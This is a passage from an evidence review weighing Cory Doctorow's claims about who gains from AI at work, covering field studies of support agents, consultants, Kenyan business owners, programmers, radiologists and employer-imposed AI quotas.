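The word "novice" covers very different people in these studies. Noy and Zhang's participants had worked in their occupations for about ten years on average, and the weak ones were those who got a poor grade on one task. The weaker consultants already worked at a highly selective firm. The support agents were closest to beginners, but their employers had hired and trained them. None of the four studies gave AI to people from outside the occupation and asked them to do the job, so the results don't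 show that AI can turn an outsider into a competent consultant or programmer.

The term "expert" is just as imprecise. In Alibaba's trial, it would have to mean the best-rated people in a group whose average tenure was four months.

### Does the narrowing survive other ways of measuring it?

Celis and colleagues define compression as a fall in the absolute gap between stronger and weaker workers, because percentage gains can mislead. The gap fell among the support agents, where the lowest fifth gained half an issue an hour and the top fifth gained nothing, and among the writers, whose grades converged in points. The consultants' gains were reported as percentages, 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half. Their gap would also have narrowed unless the top half's starting scores were more than two and a half times the bottom half's, which is unlikely.

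Ceilings are a bigger problem. A grader with a seven-point scale can't record much improvement for someone who already gets a 6. In the writing experiment, the quality of the chatbot's text was also a ceiling, because few people improved on it. Issues resolved per hour have no maximum, so a ceiling explains the top support agents' results less well. The writing and consulting experiments also set the tasks in advance, so experts got no credit for being able to take on harder work in the time saved.

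Regression to the mean is the most serious threat to the finding that novices gained most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged each agent's ranking over three months to reduce the effect of lucky months, and found that output rose among both strong and weak agents after the tool arrived, with no sign of the strong agents falling back. The consultants' gains, 43% for the bottom half and 17% for the top half, are less reliable because they compare each group's score with its own score on an earlier task. Part of the bottom half's improvement is probably regression to the mean.

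The Alibaba study may also overstate both the gain for the lowest-rated agents and the loss for the highest-rated ones. Its comparison with agents who lacked the tool should remove the rebound. But the lowest-rated agents who had the tool improved by 0.80 points from one month to the next, nearly the same as the 0.81 points the researchers attribute to the AI. That would mean equally low-rated agents without the tool hardly improved, which is surprising because a bad month is partly bad luck.

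### Harm that comes later

These studies measured results only soon after the work was done. Support customers rated their chats at the end. Graders judged the quality of the writing, and Noy and Zhang chose tasks that didn't need precise facts because checking them would have been too expensive. They think the need for fact-checking would reduce the time saved in real jobs. Alibaba's count of customers who came back within three days comes closest to measuring later harm, and it showed no improvement.

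Missed errors did almost no harm in these studies, so by the gain formula beginners should gain most. The studies are therefore strong evidence against Zuckerman's version of the skill claim, in which experts gain and novices mostly don't, at least for short tasks where mistakes do little harm. They barely test Doctorow's more modest version, because nobody had to rely on the novices' work for long.

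### Gaining from a tool the boss chose

The American company bought the AI for its support agents, and managers decided which agents would get it and when. If control meant choosing the tool, the agents' gains would be evidence against the control claim.

The agents had a good deal of control, though, over where, when and how they used the tool, which is Doctorow's test. They decided whether to use its suggestions for each reply, and followed only 38% of them on average. Their working lives also seem to have improved, as customers' messages became friendlier and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months in the job, the rate of leaving fell by about ten percentage points, from 25%, though this may overstate the tool's effect if managers gave it to people they expected to stay.

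The agents had much less control over the pace. They earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. The managers thought the AI might have increased those bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. The agents would then be in the position Doctorow describes among Amazon's programmers, free to ignore the tool but unable to reach the target without it.

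Alibaba's top agents are a harder case for the control claim. They could ignore the AI and used it in fewer than one chat in five, yet they still seem to have done worse with it. The harm apparently came from switching between customers, so the claim could be defended on the grounds that agents could not choose how many customers they served at once. But the tool did not increase the number of chats Alibaba gave them, so the extra switching seems to have been their own response to the tool.

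The results from both companies show that workers can gain from a tool imposed by management if they keep some discretion over it. They don't show how much of the gain was due to that discretion, because neither company required some agents to use the AI while letting others decide for themselves.

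## When do experienced users gain more?

Strong performers and experienced workers have gained more from AI than weaker or newer ones when they had to choose which of its suggestions to act on and a poor choice was harmful or hard to notice. The evidence comes from business owners in Kenya, open-source programmers and people directing AI agents. There is less of it than there is evidence that novices gain most, and only the Kenyan study gave AI to a random selection of both strong and weak performers. In another randomised trial, programmers who knew their projects extremely well worked more slowly with AI, which counts against both the skill claim and the control claim.

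### Kenyan business owners

Support agents and people assigned to write a press release know what they have to produce, but someone running a small business first has to work out what the problem is, and then whether advice that suits most businesses suits theirs.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested a GPT-4 adviser on 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés. According to Columbia Business School, half of them could ask it questions through WhatsApp. The others received business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers surveyed both groups about revenues and profits for about two and a half months.

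On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those doing well may have gained over 15%. The comparison with owners who lacked the assistant rules out the rebound effect.

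The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they followed. For example, the assistant might tell a café owner to cut prices, advertise and open earlier. An owner who knows that her customers come for the quick service will ignore the first suggestion, while a less perceptive one may try all three and lose money. This kind of judgment is close to what Doctorow means by discernment. But the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, and in their first draft they suggested instead that weaker owners asked about harder problems. Doing well at the start could also reflect a good location or savings, which make it easier to act on good advice.

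The result counts against the control claim. These owners chose whether to use the assistant, what to ask it, when to ask, and whether to follow its suggestions. By Doctorow's test they were centaurs, yet the weaker ones lost income. They live on their profits, so the harm goes beyond lost output. Doctorow's vibe coders can see at once whether a program works, but the effect of a price cut takes weeks to show up in the accounts, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in that time.

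### The materials-science paper

For six months in 2024 and 2025, the most impressive evidence that AI's gains go mainly to skilled users was a preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics doctoral student. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a company laboratory whose materials scientists had started using an AI tool that proposed new materials. The best scientists supposedly almost doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. The stated reason was that the best scientists could tell which of the AI's candidates were worth testing, while the others wasted time on bad ones.

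The paper examined real work over a long period, reported a very large effect and appeared to measure discernment directly. The *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it, according to Futurism, and Daron Acemoglu called it "fantastic". The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

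According to *Radiologists use AI to automate tasks, not jobs*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned parts of the research in January 2025, and Acemoglu and David Autor took the concerns to MIT. The university disavowed the paper on 16 May, writing in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT asked for the paper's withdrawal and said that its author was no longer at the university. It has not published the details of its review, citing student privacy laws.

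So neither the paper nor its collapse is evidence on whether AI's gains go mainly to skilled users. But the paper had spread widely before its collapse, so a claim that AI doubles the output of top scientists may well come from it.

### Programmers on GitHub

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Who is using AI to code?*, that AI helps experienced programmers more. They built a detector for AI-written code in the programming language Python. To train it, they took functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before AI could write them well. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers trained the detector to tell the human versions from the AI versions, then ran it on public projects from 2019 to 2024 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

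To estimate the effect on output, the researchers compared how many commits (saved batches of changes) each programmer made when using AI more and when using it less. In the first version of the paper, a programmer who went from no AI to having it write 30% of their code made 2.4% more commits. The researchers hadn't yet split this effect by experience, but they found that newer programmers used AI more, and said this would, other things equal, narrow the gap between junior and senior workers.

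The final version points the other way. Daniotti (2026) and three co-authors reported in *Science* that using AI for 29% of code, the American average at the end of 2024, was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more for senior programmers, but had no statistically significant effect for early-career programmers. Yet the newest GitHub users had AI write 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced, so how much a group uses AI is a poor guide to how much it benefits.

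This conflicts with the randomised trials by Cui and colleagues, in which less experienced developers gained more. The GitHub researchers had to rely on programmers' own changes in AI use, and an exciting new project may lead someone both to use more AI and to write more code. In one reassuring check, the detector's false alarms did not predict how much anyone produced in the years before AI coding tools. The detector's errors also probably make the effect look smaller than it is.

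Daniotti and his co-authors suggest that senior programmers understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. They didn't test this, and commit counts don't measure code quality.

### Experts and novices with the same agent

The GitHub data end in 2024, when AI mostly suggested pieces of code. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent. The participants were designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. The researchers classed eight as experts and twelve as novices, based on their answers to questions about their data-science experience.

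Participants had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, so that the company could decide whether to invest in the feature. They all used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company had once set this task for job applicants, who got several days and no AI. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving and explain what a model built on it could and couldn't show.

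Without guidance, the agent makes an error called label leakage. For example, it might mark everyone who attends few meetings as likely to leave, then train a model to predict leaving from the number of meetings people attend. The model appears to be over 90% accurate because it reproduces the agent's own rule, but it has learned nothing about who leaves.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a complete analysis with example results | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
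| Average score for valid reasoning in the finished work | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding what they had made | 51% | 22% |
| Built a model with label leakage and didn't notice | 4 of 6 who built a model | 7 of 9 who built a model |

Experts more often broke the task into parts, explored the data and steered the agent's method. The four participants who both steered the method and gave the agent detailed criticism were all experts. Novices more often pasted in the whole assignment, left the decisions to the agent and skimmed the result. Some asked the agent to check its own work, and two of them finished everything but missed the leakage.

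Ma and colleagues found a trade-off between understanding the work and finishing it. Participants with higher understanding scores completed 30% of the task on average, while the rest completed 76%. Two designers finished everything but couldn't explain how their models worked, while a data scientist who understood everything completed an eighth of the task. Even among the eight experts, three scored zero for understanding, including one who handed the job to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reading what they produced.

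Seven of the twelve novices kept less control over the agent than they had said they would, and none kept more. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand felt more confident in their results, but graders scored their work no higher.

These results don't establish that AI amplifies skill, because all 20 participants used it and the researchers couldn't measure how much anyone gained. A designer with no data-science training would probably have produced almost nothing alone in half an hour, so novices may have gained most, measured by finished work. But a prototype with a meaningless 90% accuracy would be worse than none if it led a manager to fund a useless product. The time limit also favoured people who delegated everything. With a week, the experts might have both understood the work and finished it.

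The problem was not only the AI. In a separate exercise without AI, participants reviewed an analysis with deliberate flaws. Most caught errors that were plain from the text, but none of the 20 noticed that a paragraph interpreting a negative relationship rested on correlations of about −0.005, which is practically no relationship.

### 400,000 sessions with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read the transcripts, rated how expert each person seemed at the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as software tests passing or the user confirming the result.

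Among people doing the same kind of work, at a similar estimated value, in the same month, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for everyone from intermediate level up. When something went wrong, such as a failed test, novices still reached verified success in 4% of sessions and experts in 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of these troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

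Experts also got more out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led the agent to take about 12 actions and write 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Anthropic had found earlier in the year that, in ordinary chats, the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the question.

Most of the improvement in success rates came between novice and intermediate users, which fits Autor's idea that people with some expertise could do well with AI. But success rates don't show who gained most, because we don't know how often these users would have succeeded without the agent. Experts who succeed 33% of the time with Claude Code might have completed the same tasks alone, more slowly, while novices might never have attempted them.

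The expertise rating has a flaw too. Claude rated users' expertise from the same transcript it used to judge success, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. A session that goes smoothly can make its user look expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

### Free to choose, and slower

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 that should have favoured both of Doctorow's claims. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average and contributed about 1,500 commits each. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards.

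The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, 246 in all, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers recorded their screens, reported how long they had worked and submitted the result for the project's usual review. The researchers paid them $150 an hour.

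Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Programmers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best, which fits the gain formula, since they had the least time to save on those. The AI performed poorly on such large projects and had no information about the unwritten conventions that the programmers took for granted. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to its code. They were also overconfident, and kept using a tool that they wrongly thought was saving them time. The researchers warn that the evidence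 for any single reason is only suggestive.

The trial separates two skills that Doctorow groups together as discernment, judging the AI's output and judging when to use AI. These programmers seem to have judged the AI's code well, because they rejected much of it and still met their projects' standards. But they misjudged when the tool was worth using, which matters more to Doctorow. In the recordings the researchers analysed, the programmers used AI on about five in six of the tasks where they were allowed to.

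The programmers also had as much freedom as Doctorow could want. The claim about control still partly holds, because it concerns people's working lives, and some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort. Many kept using Cursor. Workers with that freedom may reasonably accept being slower in return for an easier day, but these programmers didn't know that they were slower.

The trial studied a small and unusual group, sixteen people working on projects they knew very well, though it is often cited as proof that AI slows experts down. Becker and colleagues said programmers working on new projects or unfamiliar code might well save time. The trial also included no novices, so it can't show that less experienced programmers would have gained.

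### A follow-up that programmers didn't want to join

METR repeated the experiment from August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Group | Period | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original programmers | February–June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them who returned | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
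| 47 new programmers | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later estimates are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

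This hides the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and save 5% on the other six. The true average saving is 23%, but if the programmer submits only the six, the measured saving is 5%. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some programmers ran several agents at once, which made it hard for them to say how long any one task had taken.

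METR thinks AI was probably speeding these programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now old, but it still shows how wrong people can be about their own speed. That matters because much of the newer evidence is self-reported. For example, in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic (2026) found that 86% said AI made their work faster.

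Measuring only a programmer's own time also misses the extra work that AI creates for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than their output.

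### Knowing the job and knowing the tool

Someone can have a lot of domain skill and little skill at using AI, or the reverse. Domain skill is knowledge of the work itself, such as how a piece of software fits together or what customers want. AI-use skill is knowing which tasks to give the AI, how to describe them, and when to drop an attempt and start again. The programmers in METR's first trial were experts in their projects but not especially experienced with AI. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor.

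Willison argued in response to the trial that AI tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. If so, the slowdown would have come from inexperience with the tools. But programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down by about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Learning may take longer than that, and with 16 people the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

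In the March report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about three points within the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four after also allowing for the model, the country and the type of use. Longer-term users were also more likely to refine a piece of work with Claude over several exchanges, and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction.

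Practice may explain why experienced users do better, but early users of a new technology are often unusually technical, and people who got nothing from Claude may have left within six months. Both would make practice look more helpful than it is.

The studies of agents also can't separate knowledge of the subject from skill with AI. Ma and colleagues counted how often people already used AI for data science as part of their expertise score, so some of their experts may simply have been used to working with it. Anthropic rated Claude Code users on how precisely they gave directions and what they asked Claude to check, which someone could learn from months of using AI as well as from knowing the subject.

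Domain skill is also different from skill at programming. In Anthropic's sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must follow, and can notice when the script mishandles an unusual case. Doctorow asks that other people be able to maintain production code safely, and passing tests and a satisfied user don't show that they could.

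The two skills affect different parts of the gain formula. Someone who is good at using AI spends less time prompting and gets fewer wrong answers, which helps on almost any task. Someone who knows the domain notices more of the wrong answers that remain. That may be why Anand and Idan found that skill at using AI predicted who gained when people studied a new subject, while in Kenya the difference seems to have come from knowing which advice to ignore. No study here varied the two skills separately. To do that, researchers would have to train some experts and some novices to use AI, leave others untrained, and compare all four groups with people working without AI.

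## Do employers impose AI as Doctorow says, and does choice change the result?

Employers do impose AI. Some set monthly quotas for using it, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has dismissed engineers who didn't adopt it. Doctorow is less convincing about why employers do this. Radiologists, his standard example, have so far kept their jobs and seen their pay rise. Hardly anyone has tested whether choice changes the result. In the most direct test, workers who had to use an AI tool for three weeks were more likely to use it afterwards, but the study measured sales and use of the tool, not stress, pay or pride in the job.

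### Where the money is supposed to come from

Doctorow's explanation starts with the scale of investment in AI, which has to be paid back. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics site at the University of Texas, puts the expected investment in AI infrastructure at $4–8 trillion over the next few years. In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) considered who might pay for AI. People who use it for things that don't matter much, such as drawing their characters in a role-playing game, won't pay much. Hospitals have more money, but a mistake could kill a patient, so a skilled person has to check the output carefully, which makes the service more expensive. He couldn't think of any use that was both low-stakes and lucrative.

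In a December 2025 talk that Willison (2025) quotes, Doctorow said AI companies promise investors that when an employer replaces a worker with AI, the employer will keep half the worker's salary and pay the AI company the other half. The workers who remain then have to check the AI's output quickly.

The weak step in Doctorow's argument is the assumption that only wage cuts could pay for AI. A company may also buy it to get more work from its existing staff. Programming looks a lot like the lucrative use Doctorow couldn't think of in 2023, since a programmer can often test AI-written code before anyone relies on it. By 2026, over 70% of developers reported using AI every day, according to a survey cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

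In the book, Doctorow also relies on an MIT study that found 95% of commercial AI deployments had no measurable effect on profits. This supports his claim that vendors exaggerate, but it also means these deployments probably haven't saved their buyers much in wages.

### Buying control at a loss

Doctorow (2026) has a second explanation for why employers insist on AI even when it doesn't pay. In *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch*, he compares AI vendors with Frederick Winslow Taylor, who sold "scientific management" to factory owners more than a century ago. Taylor's men timed workers with stopwatches, prescribed every motion and set a limit in seconds for each task. They didn't ask the workers why they worked as they did. By Doctorow's account, the quotas were impossible, the prescribed motions injured people, and the businesses ended up worse off.

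Doctorow thinks owners paid Taylor because their factories had grown too big for them to watch everyone, and Taylor offered them a workforce that looked obedient. He thinks AI appeals to executives for the same reason, and that this is why people who normally demand a solid business case don't ask for one with AI.

This makes his account harder to test. Employers who buy AI to cut wages should stop if it doesn't cut them, but those who buy it to feel in control will do so even at a loss, so their financial results could not be evidence against his claim.

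Acemoglu and colleagues make a version of Doctorow's argument that economists can test. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, often because the firm depends on what they know. Managers can gain by making those workers easier to replace, even if the firm then produces less. For example, if a firm's output is worth 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to shareholders, a machine that cuts output to 95 and workers' pay to 50 leaves shareholders with 45. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere, which lowers workers' earnings. This argument doesn't require managers to enjoy controlling people, and the workers with the most to lose are often skilled.

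### Nine radiologists in ten

If radiologists used AI only as a second opinion, as Doctorow would like, radiology would become more accurate and more expensive. In the version of the sales pitch that Miessler quotes from him, a hospital instead fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays the AI company $10 million of that and keeps the rest.

A radiologist who reads 100 X-rays in an eight-hour day has nearly five minutes per X-ray. Doing the work of ten radiologists, as the pitch implies, would leave 29 seconds for each.

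American hospitals have done nothing like this. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that in 2025 American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, vacancy rates were at all-time highs, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. According to Knowable Magazine, the number of radiologists is expected to grow by at least 26% over the next three decades.

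One reason is that reading images is only part of the job. It took up 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. The share must be higher for radiologists who don't teach or carry out procedures, but even a flawless image reader couldn't do as much as nine-tenths of the work. Faster reading also creates demand for more scans. When hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, and imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60% between 2000 and 2008.

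The possible saving is also small. Radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of hospital operating costs, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

All this is strong evidence against the idea that hospitals would soon fire their radiologists. It is weaker evidence about their working conditions, since a radiologist can be well paid and still be rushed. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled while the AI was being introduced.

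Something close to Doctorow's preferred arrangement, in which a buyer pays more for a machine's second opinion, has also existed before, with much cruder software. In 2001 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began paying $7 extra per screening for computer-aided detection on mammograms. By 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But clinics that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers, and Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

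### Who takes the blame

Doctorow argues that the radiologist who survives the cuts would be there to take the blame for the AI's mistakes, as Buscaglia did for the reading list. Besides Dan Davies's "accountability sink", he uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" in his Pluralistic post on Amazon's programmers. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. An accountability sink, by contrast, can be a policy or a department.

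Radiology has rules that could produce a reverse centaur. Works in Progress reports that malpractice insurers now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". An AuntMinnie article adds that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. A hospital that wants insurance therefore needs a doctor's signature, whether or not the doctor improves the reading.

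Those rules also help keep radiologists employed, because the need for someone to blame is a reason not to fire them. Doctorow, by contrast, presents the blame and the job losses as parts of one scheme.

A doctor's signature on a diagnosis is a sham when the doctor lacks the time or authority to catch mistakes. Twenty-nine seconds per X-ray would be too short, while five minutes would probably be enough. Signing isn't a sham in itself, because doctors were answerable for their readings long before AI.

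A vendor can also take responsibility for its AI's errors. Clinics may legally use IDx-DR, which screens for eye disease in people with diabetes, without a doctor reading the image. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, reimburses clinics for damage from the system's errors if the clinic has used it exactly as the label prescribes.

### Managed by software

The clearest cases of imposed AI involve algorithmic management. Teleperformance, one of the world's largest call-centre contractors, has used AI in Colombia to analyse video and sound from cameras in employees' homes. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the system logs people as "idle" if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots of workers eating at their desks or looking at their phones. Truthdig's *AI and the Uncertain Future of Work* describes pieceworkers in the AI industry who lose pay when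 a tracker registers too few mouse clicks.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a manager who can enforce compliance has less need to encourage it with generosity, so surveillance can also let a firm share less of its profit with workers. They cite research linking surveillance to worse self-reported mental health, and undercover reporting on warehouse workers who skip bathroom breaks to keep their jobs.

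Doctorow says Amazon's warehouse workers are injured at three times the national average. This is a weak argument against quotas because the national average includes office workers. A fairer comparison would be with warehouses that do similar work without Amazon's quotas.

Workers' output doesn't always fall under such systems. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment at a company that used AI to assess employees and suggest improvements. The researchers found strong evidence that the AI's better feedback raised productivity, and also that telling employees the feedback came from AI lowered it. An employer who cared only about output might decide not to tell workers about the AI, leaving them unable to object to it.

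The best support for Doctorow here is a comparison of two apps by Acemoglu and colleagues. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant for cleaners that a start-up developed with a social enterprise employing people with disabilities. It turns work orders into prompts, explains how to remove a stubborn grease stain, and uses a camera to confirm that the job is done. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses some of its delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps differ little in their technology. They approve of Empowerment Companion because its makers designed it to support workers' autonomy, but not of Flex, which they think Amazon designed for monitoring and control.

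Three economists are making almost exactly the control claim there. They also admit they can't say which design works better, or whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

Some platforms do build tools that help the workers they manage. In China, customers expect couriers to phone them on arrival, which puts couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage. These couriers completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot to its app that turned their text into speech and the customer's speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments went on to outperform the others. The tool removed an obstacle without changing the rest of the job or giving the couriers more power over their employer.

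### A monthly quota of questions

Managers can also measure whether people use AI and punish those who don't. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a large Chinese medical-device company that gave its office, sales and research staff an assistant for searching internal documents. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month. Anyone who missed the target got a warning, then a fine of about 2% of an average month's pay.

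The order got people to try the tool. In April 2025, 31.2% of employees used it for the first time, and another 9.1% did in May. But of those who used it, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Repeated or off-task queries made up 31% of the total, and staff rushed to submit them before the monthly deadline.

After three months, branches told headquarters that employees found 200 queries difficult and time-consuming, and headquarters halved the target. It announced the change so casually that some branches switched at once while others enforced the old target until December. Gong and colleagues used the delay to compare the two groups. Under the lower target, employees sent about 30% fewer queries, and nearly all of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

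The size of that last effect is a little suspicious. Employees cut about 26 pointless queries a month on average, which at two minutes each would free less than an hour. Perhaps the end-of-month scramble had hurt sales by distracting salespeople when they were busiest. Local managers also decided when to switch, which could have biased the comparison, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups of branches beforehand.

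The company never tried removing the quota, so the study compares a strict requirement with a milder one. It still supports Doctorow on one point, because the workers knew better than their bosses how much AI use was worthwhile.

### Twice the output

The software company that He and colleagues studied imposed a target for output instead. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.) The company paid for AI tools without limits. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

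The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. Output barely changed when it announced the order. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with practice to about 1.5 times the old rate. At most a fifth of the increase came from working more days. Because developers decided when to start and how heavily to use AI, the exact size of the effect is unknown, but experience with the tools seems to have mattered far more than the announcement.

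The burden fell on code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. A larger share of approvals came without comment, and automated reviews soon covered more code than human ones. This is the job Doctorow warned about, in which people approve machine-made work faster than they can examine it. But developers didn't have to undo or repair more changes afterwards, so his other prediction, that quality would fall, hasn't come true there yet.

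In a team, each person's freedom also depends partly on what the others choose. A developer who freely decides to write more code with AI gives a colleague more to review, and the colleague has no say in it.

### Forced, barred or free to choose

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao Xinyu of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and three colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. A Chinese online education company had an AI tool that picked a teacher for each prospective student's trial class. Its sales staff used the tool for only 20% of prospective students, mostly those least likely to sign up. For three weeks, 171 salespeople either had to use the tool, couldn't use it, or could choose whether to.

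According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, the tool won customers at about the same rate as the staff's own choices and saved them effort. After the experiment, people who had been forced to use it were more likely to keep using it. Those whose sales had risen most during the three weeks used it most, and used it more on promising customers. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* notes that the control group showed no such pattern, which suggests that people learned from their results and didn't merely form a habit.

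When these salespeople could choose, they tried the tool only on customers who were unlikely to buy, so they didn't find out what it could do. METR's programmers made the opposite mistake, choosing to use AI that was slowing them down. If choosing well depends on experience, a worker who has never tried a tool isn't in a much better position to choose than one who has to use it.

Still, the compulsion was mild. It lasted three weeks and covered one chore, and afterwards the staff could choose whether to continue. Doctorow objects to arrangements that set workers' pace and leave them with the blame, and a trial period needn't do either. Cao also warns that pressure without a clear explanation may increase resistance. The experiment shows that compulsion doesn't always spoil a tool for its users, but it didn't test a permanent quota.

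### Choosing more work

People can use AI to work themselves harder without being told to. EMARKETER's *AI speeds output but expands workload and pressure* summarises an eight-month *Harvard Business Review* study of a 200-person American technology company. Staff mostly took up AI by choice. Their work sped up, they took on more responsibilities, and AI-assisted tasks spread into more hours. Doctorow could say that employees who see their colleagues speeding up aren't really free to stay slow. That may well be true, but "conscripted" would then cover most ambitious people in competitive offices.

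Whether people like working faster seems to depend on what happens to the time they save. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers who saved more time with AI reported a bigger improvement in job satisfaction. Workers put only part of that time into extra output and keep some for leisure or for tasks they find more fulfilling. The paper argues that reaching AI's full productivity gains will probably take performance incentives and redesigned jobs, which would turn more of the saved time into output. A manager could read this as advice to take back the saved time, which goes with higher satisfaction, though that link is only a correlation.

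A worker who sets all the terms can still feel less in charge. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* describes experiments in which people who moved from working with AI to working alone regained their sense of control but enjoyed the work less. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who had pasted in AI answers were 21% less satisfied with their results when they went back to writing by hand. These participants had no boss raising their quotas. Their losses came from handing over the work itself, which Doctorow's test doesn't measure.

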